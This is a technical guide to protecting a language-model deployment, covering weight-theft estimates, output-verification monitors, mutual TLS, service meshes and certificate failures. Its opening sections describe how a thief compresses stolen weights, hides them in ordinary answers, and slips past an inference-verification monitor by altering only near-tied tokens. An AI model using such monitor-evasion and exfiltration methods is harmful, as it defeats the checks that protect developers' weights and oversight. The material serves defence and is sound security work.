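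A thief can compress a model more heavily than someone who needs to run the compressed version, because the stolen copy only has to be good enough to repair later with further training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

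At that ratio, the 600 GB shrinks to about 43 GB:

| Limit on outgoing data | 600 GB | 43 GB |
|---|---|---|
| None (10 Gbit/s) | 8 minutes | 34 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s, enough for streamed messages | 5.6 days | 9.5 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 56 days | 4 days |
| 160 kbit/s, the text alone | 347 days | 25 days |

The figures in the right-hand column are based on weights that use 16 bits per parameter. Many companies already serve models at 8 bits, which would halve the thief's gain. The evidence for larger models is mixed. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter, though with only a twentieth of the retraining. Brown and colleagues mention compression of up to 100-fold and suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might allow 160-fold, but they measured only the error in that model's weights and did not test its answers.

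For the example company, the main lesson is to set the cap close to real traffic. The gateway can strip unnecessary fields from the servers' messages. It can also compress the text, an idea that Brown and colleagues credit to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A daily limit also helps, because without one a thief could send data all night at the rate allowed for the busiest minute. Anthropic introduced egress bandwidth controls in 2025 to protect its models' weights.

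### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

If the gateway allows only text at a normal rate, a thief can still hide data in the choice of words and collect it through customer accounts. Brown and colleagues estimate the time in days as

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the bits sent to each user a day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

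The paper's main case is a thief stealing a model of 28.8 trillion bits through 200,000 accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day. If a tenth of the output carries stolen data, the theft takes 6,000 days, or 188 if the model is compressed 32-fold. If the theft has a 0.1% chance of being stopped each day, compression raises its chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and under 4 with it.

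A smaller service produces much less text in which a thief can hide data. Suppose one dishonest customer receives a tenth of all the example company's text, and a tenth of that text carries hidden data. Stealing the full weights would take about 95 years, or 7 with the 14-fold compression. The company should worry much more about an open egress rule or a leaked storage key.

The developers of the most advanced models face more capable attackers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five security levels. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise them by the attackers each level would probably stop:

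| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by those institutions |

Rinberg and colleagues, who include Keri Warr of Anthropic, want to help developers move from level 3 to level 4. In their method, a trusted second server repeats the model's calculation with the same prompt and the same seed, the starting value that determines the pseudo-random numbers used to choose each token. The server then compares the two sets of tokens, which should differ if a thief changed some of the originals to carry data.

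They estimate that this would slow a thief by a factor of at least 200 on one model with 30 billion parameters. With a 1 TB model and 1 TB of traffic a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. However, the false-alarm rate is a problem. The paper gives it as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to each token, the servers in the example would produce up to 50 false alarms a second at the higher rate and one every two seconds at the lower.

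False alarms occur because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from run to run. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found mismatches of this kind in 41% to 87% of the answers from four models. They therefore give little weight to mismatches at near-ties and combine the evidence from many answers.

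Their monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. Suppose that at most 10% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor might multiply the score by 2.8 after each answer that contains a mismatch and by 0.8 after each answer that doesn't. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is then at most 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If an attack raises the share of mismatches to 50%, the average multiplier is 1.8 and the score climbs quickly. The real monitor averages seven such scores and raises an alarm at 200. Honest traffic has at most a 1% chance of triggering the alarm, however long the monitor runs, provided the prompts and software stay similar to those used to set it up.

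The monitor raised an alarm in every simulated attack by a thief who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seed can change only tokens that were nearly tied, and some of these attacks went undetected for all 250 answers in the test. On one model, the thief could hide 0.03 bits per token without detection. At that rate, even a thief who received every answer from the example's servers would need about 1,000 years to steal the weights, or about 70 with compression. Stealing a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400 tokens, which one customer could collect in an afternoon.

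## Setting up mutual TLS between the parts of a deployment

The firewall in the example deployment identifies the gateway by its address or security group, so any other program on the gateway's machine could also connect to the GPU servers. Prompts also still cross the internal network unencrypted. Mutual TLS addresses both problems because it encrypts each connection and each side checks the other's certificate.

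### The handshake, message by message

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on keys and prove who they are. Rescorla, in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out the current rules, a 2026 revision of the 2018 standard known as RFC 8446. When the gateway connects to a GPU server, the gateway is the client, and ten messages pass between them:

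| Sender | Message | Purpose | Only in mutual TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | ClientHello | Offers algorithms, with a random value and a key share | |
| GPU server | ServerHello | Chooses the algorithms and returns its own key share | |
| GPU server | EncryptedExtensions | Settles remaining options | |
| GPU server | CertificateRequest | Asks the gateway for a certificate | Yes |
| GPU server | Certificate | Presents the server's certificate | |
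| GPU server | CertificateVerify | Proves possession of the server's private key | |
| GPU server | Finished | Confirms the keys and the whole exchange | |
| Gateway | Certificate | Presents the gateway's certificate | Yes |
| Gateway | CertificateVerify | Proves possession of the gateway's private key | Yes |
| Gateway | Finished | Confirms the keys and the whole exchange | |

A key share is the public half of a temporary key pair. Each end combines its own private half with the other's public half, which gives both the same secret. They encrypt everything after ServerHello, so an eavesdropper can't see either certificate.

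The gateway proves that it holds its certificate's private key with a signature in the CertificateVerify message. The certificate alone is not enough, because anyone can copy it. The signature covers 64 spaces, the label "TLS 1.3, client CertificateVerify", a zero byte, and a hash of every handshake message so far, including the gateway's certificate. Each handshake contains fresh random values, so a recorded signature is useless on another connection. Servers sign a different label, which stops an attacker from passing off a server's signature as a client's. The gateway then sends a Finished message containing a code that only someone with the new keys could compute. The code will not match if anyone has altered a handshake message in transit.

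### What each side then knows

By checking the server's messages, the gateway verifies that the other end holds the private key for its certificate and that a trusted CA vouched for the name in it. The gateway still has to compare that name with the name it expects, because TLS leaves the interpretation of certificates to the software that uses TLS.

The GPU server authenticates the gateway only if it requires a valid client certificate. The TLS standard allows a server to continue the connection and treat the client as unauthenticated when the client sends an empty Certificate message or a certificate from an unknown CA. Many programs therefore have separate settings for requesting and requiring a client certificate.

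A client such as the gateway can't tell for certain whether the server accepted its certificate, as Rescorla points out. To test that the server requires one, the operator has to connect without a certificate and check that the server refuses. The client may report a successful handshake just before the server closes the connection, so the test should send a request and wait for the response.

After a full handshake, a server can issue a ticket that lets the client reconnect for up to seven days without showing its certificate again. If the gateway's certificate lasts 24 hours, the ticket could outlive it by six days. The standard allows a server to keep issuing new tickets indefinitely, but recommends a limit that takes the certificate's lifetime into account. The example's gateway opens few connections and keeps them open, so the company can turn tickets off. It should also close each connection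 after a few hours, because TLS checks certificates only when a connection starts.

### Who runs the certificate authority

For internal connections, the company should run its own CA. If the GPU servers accepted client certificates from a public CA, anyone could get a certificate from that CA and pass the check.

Public CAs are also phasing out client certificates. Encryption Consulting, which sells certificate services, reports in *Understanding Chrome’s Root Program Policy v1.8* that new intermediate CAs trusted by Chrome have been allowed to issue only server certificates since 15 June 2026, and that the same limit will apply to the certificates themselves from 15 March 2027. A business customer that identifies itself to the gateway with a public certificate will have to switch to a private one.

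A private CA usually has two levels. The root key signs an intermediate certificate and then stays offline, and the intermediate key signs everything else. If an intruder steals the intermediate key, the company can replace it without changing the root that every machine trusts. Istio, a widely used open-source service mesh, creates a root key during installation and keeps it in the cluster, but its documentation recommends an offline root for production.

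### The name in the certificate

Web certificates carry host names, which suit a public gateway but not containers that come and go. SPIFFE, an open standard for naming software, identifies a workload by its job instead. A SPIFFE identity looks like a web address:

spiffe://example.internal/ns/serving/sa/gateway

The part after the double slash is the trust domain, which other programs use to determine whose CA to check against. The rest is a path the operator chooses. Istio fills it with the Kubernetes namespace, here "serving", and the service account, an identity that Kubernetes gives to programs, here "gateway".

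Kubernetes assigns a service account called "default" to any pod that doesn't name one. If the gateway, vLLM and a test tool all use it, they all get the same identity, and no access rule can separate them. The company therefore needs a separate service account for each component before it issues any certificates.

Ordinary TLS clients check for a host name and ignore SPIFFE addresses. A SPIFFE certificate can include both, which helps when only one end supports SPIFFE.

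### How a new workload earns a certificate

A new container must prove to the CA that it is the gateway. The usual method is attestation, in which the CA relies on information the platform already has about the container. This avoids giving the container a password, which would be another secret that could leak.

With Istio, a helper process beside the workload generates a private key, which never leaves the pod. The helper sends the CA a signing request and a short-lived token that Kubernetes issued to that pod. The CA validates the token with Kubernetes and finds out which service account it belongs to, then signs a certificate with the matching name.

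SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, also works outside Kubernetes, so it would suit the example's plain servers. An agent on each machine first proves the machine's identity, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider. When a program requests a certificate, the agent uses the operating system to identify the user and program file behind the request. It issues a certificate only if the operator has registered that combination.

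Attestation is only as reliable as the platform. Anyone who can create a pod under the gateway's service account receives a valid gateway certificate. An intruder with root access to a machine can usually impersonate every workload on it. The company should therefore limit who may deploy to the "serving" namespace as strictly as it limits access to the CA.

### Lifetime and renewal

A short certificate lifetime limits how long a stolen key works, but it also leaves less time to restore the CA after an outage before certificates expire. If a certificate lasts L hours and the software renews it after a fraction f of that time, existing workloads can keep running through a CA outage of at least L × (1 − f) hours.

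| Default | Lifetime | Usual renewal | Outage that running workloads survive | Longest use of a stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Istio | 24 hours | After 12 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| SPIRE | 1 hour | After 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

New workloads can't start during an outage in either case. For a small company with nobody on duty at night, 24 hours is the better choice, because an intruder who can steal a key from a server can probably steal its replacement too.

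The program also has to load the new certificate. vLLM reads its certificate only at start-up unless the operator sets "--enable-ssl-refresh". Without that option, every renewal requires restarting the server and loading 600 GB of weights again.

### Which type of key

Until recently this choice hardly mattered. Most operators picked 2,048-bit RSA keys or elliptic-curve keys on the 256-bit curve P-256. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) explains that experts expected a quantum computer to break P-256 and the larger P-384 together, so the larger curve seemed to add nothing, and P-256 was faster.

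Then, on 2 December 2026, NSA told the operators of US national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, but they said that NIST's post-quantum standards are not among them and that there is no immediate threat to the public.

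The evidence suggests a weakness in 256-bit curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from NSA's wording that P-256 and Curve25519 are probably broken or much weaker than expected. A day later, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting CAs with P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, is more cautious. NSA told organisations to look for curves other than P-384 and P-521, but it normally approves only one algorithm of each kind, so the omission of a curve doesn't prove that it is weak. Chrome's decision is harder to dismiss, since Hurst found that Google's own CA has the most certificates to replace.

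Chrome's rule doesn't apply to private CAs, so nothing will force the example company to act. It should still change, because a new key type costs a private CA very little:

| Use | Choice for now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CA keys | P-384, or RSA of at least 3,072 bits | They last for years, and a forged CA signature admits anyone |
| Workload keys | The same | They expire within a day, so they can follow the CA keys |
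| Key exchange | X25519MLKEM768 | Protects recorded prompts from later decryption |

The key exchange is the most urgent part to protect against quantum computers, because an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it later by breaking the key exchange. Breaking a signature key later wouldn't expose that traffic. X25519MLKEM768 combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM, a post-quantum method, and stays secure if either method does. OpenSSL has offered it by default since version 3.5, so the company mainly has to check which version its container images include.

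Valsorda treats RSA and P-384 only as a stopgap before post-quantum signatures. Google Chrome's *Moving Forward Together* notes that a post-quantum signature can be more than 20 times larger than those in common use. That size is a serious problem for a browser that opens thousands of connections, but much less of one for a gateway that keeps a few connections open for hours.

Default key settings can be out of date. SPIRE has long used P-256 keys by default, and the TLS standard still accepts 224-bit curves. The standard's minimum for RSA is 2,048 bits, which recent work supports. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents cut the cost of forging signatures and factoring keys at 1,024 bits, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

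To replace a CA key without an outage, the company adds the new root to every machine's trusted list, issues new certificates from it, and removes the old root once the last old certificate has expired.

### Mutual TLS in the inference server

The simplest arrangement uses the inference server's own settings. Their coverage varies by server, and TensorFlow Serving, Google's older inference server, has much the same gap as Triton.

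| Software | What its mutual TLS can cover | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Every path on the web port | The gRPC port and traffic between servers |
| Triton | gRPC | The web and metrics services |
| Ray | gRPC between machines and from clients | The dashboard and Jobs service on port 8265 |
| TensorFlow Serving | gRPC | The web interface |

vLLM needs its own certificate and key, a file of trusted CAs, and "--ssl-cert-reqs 2", which requires a client certificate. The default value, 0, doesn't ask for one. Unlike the API key, this setting protects /pause and /invocations as well as the paths under /v1. However, vLLM has no setting for which names it accepts, so any certificate from the trusted CA opens every path. Kubernetes' ordinary health checks will also fail, because they can't present a certificate.

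Ray's TLS settings would not have stopped the ShadowRay attacks, which came through port 8265. The shared token covers that port and, according to Ray's documentation, is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61. But the token never expires, and clients send it unencrypted over HTTP. Ray's developers recommend protecting it with a TLS proxy or a VPN.

### Mutual TLS at the gateway and in a proxy

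As the client, the gateway must present its own certificate and verify those of the servers behind it. Nginx can do both, but its "proxy_ssl_verify" setting is off by default. With that default, Nginx encrypts the connection without checking the server's identity, and would send customers' prompts to an impostor.

A small proxy on each GPU server can do what vLLM's settings can't. In the example, the proxy would listen on 10.0.2.11, port 8000, while vLLM listened on 127.0.0.1, port 8000. The proxy requires a certificate, checks that the name in it belongs to the gateway, and passes the request to vLLM on the same server. Envoy, the proxy that Istio uses, can match SPIFFE names. The firewall rules stay the same because the port doesn't change.

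This is probably the best design for three machines. A company with dozens of services would have to write and maintain dozens of such configurations, and a service mesh automates that work.

### Mutual TLS in a service mesh

A mesh intercepts a workload's traffic and sends it through a proxy that handles certificates and access rules. The application still sends plain HTTP and needs no changes. Istio can run a proxy beside each workload, called a sidecar, or use one proxy on each machine for all the workloads there, which it calls ambient mode.

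| | Sidecar | Per-node proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Private keys | One workload's key in each proxy | Keys for every meshed workload on the machine in one proxy |
| Rules about web paths | Yes | Only with an extra proxy, called a waypoint |
| Adding or updating the proxy | Usually restarts the workload | Leaves the workload running, though an update may interrupt connections |

The last row matters more for models than for most software, because updating a sidecar normally replaces the whole pod and vLLM then has to load its weights again. But an intruder who takes over a per-node proxy gets the keys for several identities at once. This risk is smaller on a GPU server that runs only vLLM, where the proxy holds few other keys, so the per-node design is attractive there.

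NIST has endorsed this general approach in two documents by Ramaswamy Chandramouli and Zack Butcher. SP 800-204A (2020) recommends proxies that receive their identities, certificates and rules from a central control system. SP 800-207A (2023) lists five checks for each request: an encrypted connection, authentication of the calling service, permission for that service, authentication of the end user, and permission for the user. Mutual TLS provides only the first two. Both documents give sound design advice, but neither measures how many attacks the approach prevents. Butcher also works for Tetrate, which sells software based on Istio.

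### From permissive to strict mode

Suppose the example company already runs its containers on Kubernetes and adds Istio with sidecars. Istio starts in permissive mode, in which a workload's proxy accepts both mutual TLS and plain traffic. Nothing breaks, but nothing is mandatory either. The company can tighten this in stages:

1. Give the gateway, vLLM and the monitoring system separate service accounts.
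2. Add sidecars to the gateway and then to one vLLM server at a time. The gateway's sidecar switches to mutual TLS automatically when the other end supports it.
3. Watch for plain traffic for a week that includes a restart and a deployment. Istio's request statistics have a label, "connection_security_policy", that shows which requests arrived over mutual TLS.
4. Find the sender of each remaining plain request. Typical ones are a monitoring agent outside the mesh or a forgotten test script.
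5. Switch one vLLM server to strict mode, which refuses plain traffic, and switch the other after a day without errors.
6. Add an access rule that lets only the gateway's identity call the inference paths, along with the health and metrics paths it needs.

After the fifth step, where many operators might stop, every connection is encrypted and authenticated. Authentication only establishes who is calling, so if the company has 40 services in the mesh, strict mode alone lets all 40 pause vLLM or try to replace its weights.

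| Request to vLLM | Permissive, no access rule | Strict, no access rule | Strict, with the access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway calls /v1/chat/completions | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Gateway calls /pause | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| Another service with a certificate calls any path | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| A program without a certificate calls any path | Accepted | Refused | Refused |

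The rule should list what it allows. In Istio, once a workload has an "allow" rule, its proxy refuses any traffic that doesn't match one. A "deny" rule that names a forbidden service is weaker because, in permissive mode, that service could bypass its sidecar and send plaintext traffic, which carries no identity and so doesn't match the rule.

KServe, an open-source system for running models on Kubernetes, needs a slightly longer list of allowed callers. It can use another program, Knative, to start and stop copies of a model according to demand. Knative's components collect statistics, check health and sometimes pass on customers' requests, so KServe's instructions for Istio combine strict mode with a rule that admits those components. If a company allows only the gateway, its models may no longer start or scale correctly.

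Strict mode also does nothing for a pod without a sidecar proxy, and Istio doesn't add one to pods that share the host's network. The company can detect a missing proxy by calling vLLM from a test pod outside the mesh, which should fail. It should then call a harmless path such as /version from a service inside the mesh that the access rule should block. If that call succeeds, the rule isn't working.

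### Traffic that mutual TLS usually misses

These designs protect requests to the inference server but usually not the traffic between GPU workers on different machines. According to vLLM's security guide, operators should keep that traffic on an isolated network. The workers exchange partial results through NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, which has no mutual TLS. A service mesh intercepts connections in the operating system's kernel. RDMA transfers bypass the kernel, so neither a mesh nor a host firewall can intercept them.

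The amount of data is a further obstacle. Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 810 GB, has 126 layers and represents each token as 16,384 numbers, or about 33 KB at two bytes per number. If the company split every layer across its two servers, the servers would have to combine results twice per layer, or 252 times per token. At 5,000 tokens a second, each server would send about 41 GB a second, or 330 Gbit/s. If one server instead held the first 63 layers and the other held the rest, each token would cross once, and the traffic would be about 1.3 Gbit/s, which an encrypted tunnel can easily carry. Processing customers' prompts adds to both figures.

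Cache transfers need protection for a different reason: they contain a transformed copy of what the customer wrote, which an operator should treat as equally private. Some deployments process the prompt on one server and generate the answer on another, so the first server sends its stored results to the second. For the same model, these results take up about half a megabyte per token, or about 5 GB for a 10,000-token prompt.

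Four substitutes work below the level of the application:

| Method | What it protects | RDMA traffic | How it identifies the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec | Packets between machines | Only if the network card does the encryption | A certificate or shared key per machine |
| WireGuard | Packets between machines | Not covered | A fixed public key per machine |
| MACsec | Everything on one Ethernet link | Covered on Ethernet, with a suitable card | A certificate or shared key per device |
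| Separate physical network | Access to the cables and switches | Isolated but not encrypted | It doesn't |

All four identify machines at best, so any program on an approved server can use the connection. MACsec also decrypts traffic at each switch, so the operator has to trust the switches.

WireGuard is the easiest to set up, but *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) lists it among the programs that use Curve25519, one of the curves Valsorda suspects. WireGuard's designers deliberately gave it no choice of algorithms, but operators can add a shared secret key for each pair of machines, which protects the traffic even if the curve is broken. The example company should do this for its administrators' VPN as well. IPsec can negotiate other algorithms, so it is the safer choice for a new link that has to last.

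If the company owned its two servers and spread a model over both, a cable directly connecting their second network cards would be enough for most purposes. In a rented cloud, the company would have to rely on the provider's isolation or add IPsec. NCCL selects a network route automatically and may use RDMA instead of the IPsec tunnel, so the operator has to configure it to use the tunnel and check the tunnel's traffic counters while the model runs.

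### Keys and tokens for outside customers

Client certificates work well inside a deployment because software can issue and renew them automatically. Customers have no such system, so each would have to create a private key, store it safely and renew the certificate on time. A small customer may have nobody who knows how. Certificates also fail when a customer's office network decrypts and inspects outgoing traffic, because the inspection device doesn't have the customer's key.

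For most customers, an API key over ordinary TLS is the better choice. It works with standard client libraries, and the gateway can revoke a key immediately. Signed tokens suit larger services because the gateway can verify the signature without a database, and the token can include its expiry time and the list of models the customer may use. A token normally stays valid until it expires, so its lifetime should be short.

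Client certificates make sense for a few business customers who send sensitive data and have staff to manage the certificates. The company should use a separate CA for them, so that a customer's certificate can never pass as an internal one. It can also tie a signed token to a customer's certificate by including the certificate's hash in the token, as specified in RFC 8705. Someone who steals the token then can't use it without the certificate's private key.

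Whichever method the customer uses, vLLM sees only the gateway's certificate, so the gateway has to record which customer sent each request.

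## What mutual TLS costs and how it fails

For the example company, mutual TLS would probably add a few milliseconds to answers that take several seconds. The harder part is keeping every certificate valid and making sure the software checks them. A mistake can stop the service or let in the wrong caller.

### The cost of encryption and the cost of a mesh

*Performance Comparison of Service Mesh Frameworks* (Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues, 2024) separates the two sources of overhead by running the same test on a Kubernetes cluster with no protection, with mutual TLS alone, and with each of four service meshes. A load generator sent requests to a simple web server that waited 200 milliseconds (ms) before each reply to imitate real work. Each test ran for five minutes at 320, 3,200 or 12,800 requests a second, with two requests a second on every connection.

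The main measure was 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finished. Mutual TLS alone raised it by at most 3%, but the artificial wait makes that percentage look smaller. With a baseline of 220 ms, 3% is about 7 ms, or a third of the 20 ms that the computers and network took on their own. Processor and memory use rose by up to 100%, but from a very low level. At 3,200 requests a second, the client and server together used a fifth of one processor core without mutual TLS.

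The meshes add much more latency. The table shows their results at 3,200 requests a second against a baseline of 0.22 seconds. Linkerd is another mesh that uses sidecars, and Cilium handles most traffic in the Linux kernel.

| Mesh | Added latency, same machine | Added latency, different machines | Added processor cores, different machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istio, ambient mode | 0.02 s | 0.03 s | 0.47 |
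| Linkerd | 0.09 s | 0.08 s | 0.37 |
| Cilium | 0.22 s | 0.22 s | 0.13 |
| Istio, sidecars | 0.38 s | 0.37 s | 1.48 |

Cilium deliberately leaves traffic between two programs on the same machine unencrypted, so its same-machine figure isn't comparable with the others. This should make it faster there, and the researchers write that its latency fell to about the level of ambient mode. But their tables list 0.22 seconds whether or not the programs share a machine, so either the text or the tables must be wrong. An eavesdropper would need control of the machine to read the unencrypted traffic, and could then probably read the prompts from memory. But a company that has promised to encrypt all internal traffic can't rely on Cilium alone.

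In one of the study's tests, mutual TLS accounted for little of Istio's slowness, which contradicts the explanation in the study's introduction. The test measured the maximum throughput of Istio's sidecars, which was only 5% of that of a cluster without a mesh. Turning off mutual TLS made almost no difference, and turning off statistics collection helped only slightly. With both mutual TLS and HTTP parsing off, throughput was nearly five times as high as with only mutual TLS off.

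HTTP parsing takes a lot of work because the proxy has to split each request into its method, path and headers, check them, and put the request back together. With a sidecar at each end, this happens twice before the application parses the request again. The company can't turn parsing off because its rules about web paths depend on it. Without parsing, a sidecar could recognise the gateway's certificate but couldn't distinguish a request for /v1/chat/completions from one for /pause. Ambient mode is fast partly because its per-node proxy doesn't read web paths.

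In *MESHLIB*, Mostafaei and Van Liempd (2026) found that Cilium's latency overhead roughly tripled when it had to enforce rules about web requests. Parsing was again the main cause, accounting for 62 to 77% of the increase. Their software, Meshlib, moves these checks into a library inside the application, which has to parse the request anyway. On a simulated railway-booking site with 37 services and 126 access rules, Meshlib had lower latency than Istio, Linkerd or unmodified Cilium.

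Meshlib would not help the example company yet, because it works only with Java programs built on Spring Boot and vLLM is written mainly in Python. Meshlib's checks also run inside the application, so an intruder who controls the application could bypass them, whereas a sidecar is a separate process. The test ran on a single machine and didn't measure the overhead of mutual TLS separately.

*MANATEE* (2026), which describes a platform for testing mobile-network software, suggests that Istio's 380 ms is unusual. In its comparison, Istio's sidecars had an overhead of 60 to 75%, but the added time was well below 1 ms. The sidecars in the 2024 test were probably close to overload, with requests queuing. At that test's highest load, Istio handled only 6,868 of the intended 12,800 requests a second.

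### Estimating the cost for a language model

Much of the overhead of mutual TLS comes from opening connections, but a gateway can open a connection once and reuse it. Rahul, Hanawal and colleagues (2026), in *PQC Migration*, timed new mutual TLS connections that each carried one small web request. A connection took about 16.5 ms between two containers on the same computer. With a simulated network delay of 10 ms, it took about 98 ms, because several messages must cross the network in turn. The quantum-resistant key exchange X25519MLKEM768 added about 2 ms without the simulated delay and no measurable time with it.

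Two other papers measured encrypted gateways on real language-model traffic. Both gateways also use attestation, in which the hardware proves what software is running, so the results are only a rough guide to mutual TLS. The gateway in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) added a median of 5.7 ms to a small request and 12 ms to open each session, and it didn't make the text arrive less evenly. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), setting up an encrypted session took about 4 ms at the 95th percentile, while the median answer took about 3.3 seconds.

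The overhead for the example company is therefore inferred from these figures, not measured. Suppose an average answer has 250 tokens and takes five seconds. At full load, the two GPU servers finish 20 answers a second, a sixteenth of the lightest load in the 2024 mesh test. Even if the gateway opened a new connection for every request, 16.5 ms would be 0.3% of the time a customer waits. If it reused each connection for a few hours, the handshake would add almost no time per request. Encrypting the text and passing it through a proxy would still add probably a few milliseconds.

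This estimate doesn't apply to every model. An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for search, might answer in 10 ms. Opening a new connection for each request would then take longer than running the model.

### Whether it prevents intrusions

The benefit is much harder to measure. Neither the performance studies nor NIST's guidance on service meshes counted attacks. A direct comparison would need many companies. Suppose 4% of companies without mutual TLS had a serious breach in a year, compared with 2% of similar companies that used it. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need this many companies in each group:

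n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,137

Mutual TLS would probably have kept strangers out of the Ray dashboards, but so would a simpler firewall rule. It would not have stopped the attackers from spreading within a cluster, because Ray's own connections would have had valid certificates.

A flaw in vLLM let any machine on the network read customers' prompts from an internal socket. Mutual TLS would have been more useful against this flaw, provided a proxy protected the socket. It therefore helps most clearly against an intruder who is inside the network but doesn't yet control a machine with a useful certificate. It is unclear how often intruders are in that position.

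A company with dozens of services has many such machines, so it probably gains more from mutual TLS. In the example, the firewall already lets only the gateway reach port 8000, so mutual TLS mainly prevents anyone else on the network from reading the prompts.

### When a certificate expires

An expired certificate can do far more harm than a few milliseconds of added latency. In December 2018, up to 32 million people on O2's mobile network in Britain lost data service for most of a day, and SoftBank's network in Japan failed for several hours. Ericsson, which supplied software to both, traced the problem mainly to an expired certificate in that software. The certificate may not have been for mutual TLS, but an expired mutual TLS certificate can cause the same kind of sudden failure.

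In the example deployment, the failure might start slowly, because existing connections would keep working after certificate expiry. The GPU servers would become unreachable one at a time as the gateway reopened its connections, and an administrator could easily mistake this for a hardware fault.

The company should monitor the certificate that each server presents on a live connection, not just the file on disk, because the server may still be using an old copy. If one of Istio's 24-hour certificates drops below 10 hours remaining, renewal has probably failed, and the company still has most of a working day to fix it.

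The CA's own certificates last for years, so somebody needs a reminder months before they expire. If the root expires, every connection that depends on it can fail, even if all the other certificates are new.

### Certificates that prove too little

Some servers have the opposite problem and accept certificates long after they expire. *Mutual TLS in Practice* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.2 billion mutual TLS connections that crossed the border of a US university's network between May 2022 and March 2024. Some clients presented certificates that had expired more than 1,000 days earlier, and the servers still completed the handshake.

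Apple had issued 337 of one group of 339 certificates that had expired about 1,000 days earlier, and clients used them to connect to Apple's own servers. Apple may have chosen to accept them so that old devices would keep working, and its software could still have refused requests after the handshake. On an ordinary company's server, an accepted expired certificate more likely means that nobody turned on expiry checking.

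More than 13 million connections, about 1% of the total, had the same certificate at both ends. Both ends hold the same private key, so anyone who steals it from one can impersonate the other. Over half of these connections were inbound and used certificates from Globus, a file-transfer service. Those certificates last only 14 days, which limits the damage from a stolen key. Shared certificates also appeared in connections from 4,403 clients to a maker of dialysis machines.

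The study's most alarming figure is harder to interpret. The introduction reports that 37.84% of all connections lacked a valid client issuer, but a later section gives the same percentage for client certificates in outbound traffic only. The study counts an issuer as missing when the certificate's issuer field has no organisation name. A private CA can omit that name and still sign the certificate properly, and a server can verify the signature. The figure is therefore good evidence that issuer fields are filled in carelessly, but it doesn't show that more than a third of the connections were open to impostors.

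These findings apply only partly to traffic inside a cluster. The researchers recorded only connections that crossed the university's border, and nearly two-thirds of the inbound ones went to its health system. They also couldn't see the certificates in TLS 1.3 connections, which made up 41% of all TLS connections. A mesh that automatically gives each workload a new certificate every day is unlikely to produce shared keys or certificates that expired three years ago.

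The risk is greater for a company that sets up mutual TLS by hand. Someone at the example company might copy one certificate to all three machines to save time, and an intruder on a GPU server could then pose as the gateway. The company can test for this and similar mistakes by presenting certificates that a GPU server ought to refuse:

| Certificate presented to a GPU server | What it means if the server accepts it |
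|---|---|
| An expired gateway certificate | The server ignores expiry dates |
| A certificate with the gateway's name from an untrusted test CA | The server doesn't check who signed it |
| The other GPU server's certificate | The server accepts any name from the company's CA |

The third test also fails if all the machines share one certificate, because the server can't distinguish its neighbour from the gateway.

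### Errors in software that reads certificates

Correct certificates don't help if a program misreads them. In 2023, a security researcher at GitHub looked for such errors, mainly in Java programs, and described three kinds in the GitHub article *mTLS*.

The first error is trusting the wrong certificate in a chain. A client can send several certificates, its own first, then those of the CAs that vouch for it. Java's TLS library verifies only the first one. Keycloak, an open-source login server, searched the whole list for a certificate with the expected name. A caller with one valid certificate could therefore add a homemade one in someone else's name, and Keycloak would accept the caller under that name.

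Keycloak's developers fixed this by using only the first certificate. To check another program, a tester can send a valid certificate followed by one they made themselves with a different name. The program should either refuse the connection or identify the caller by the name in the first certificate.

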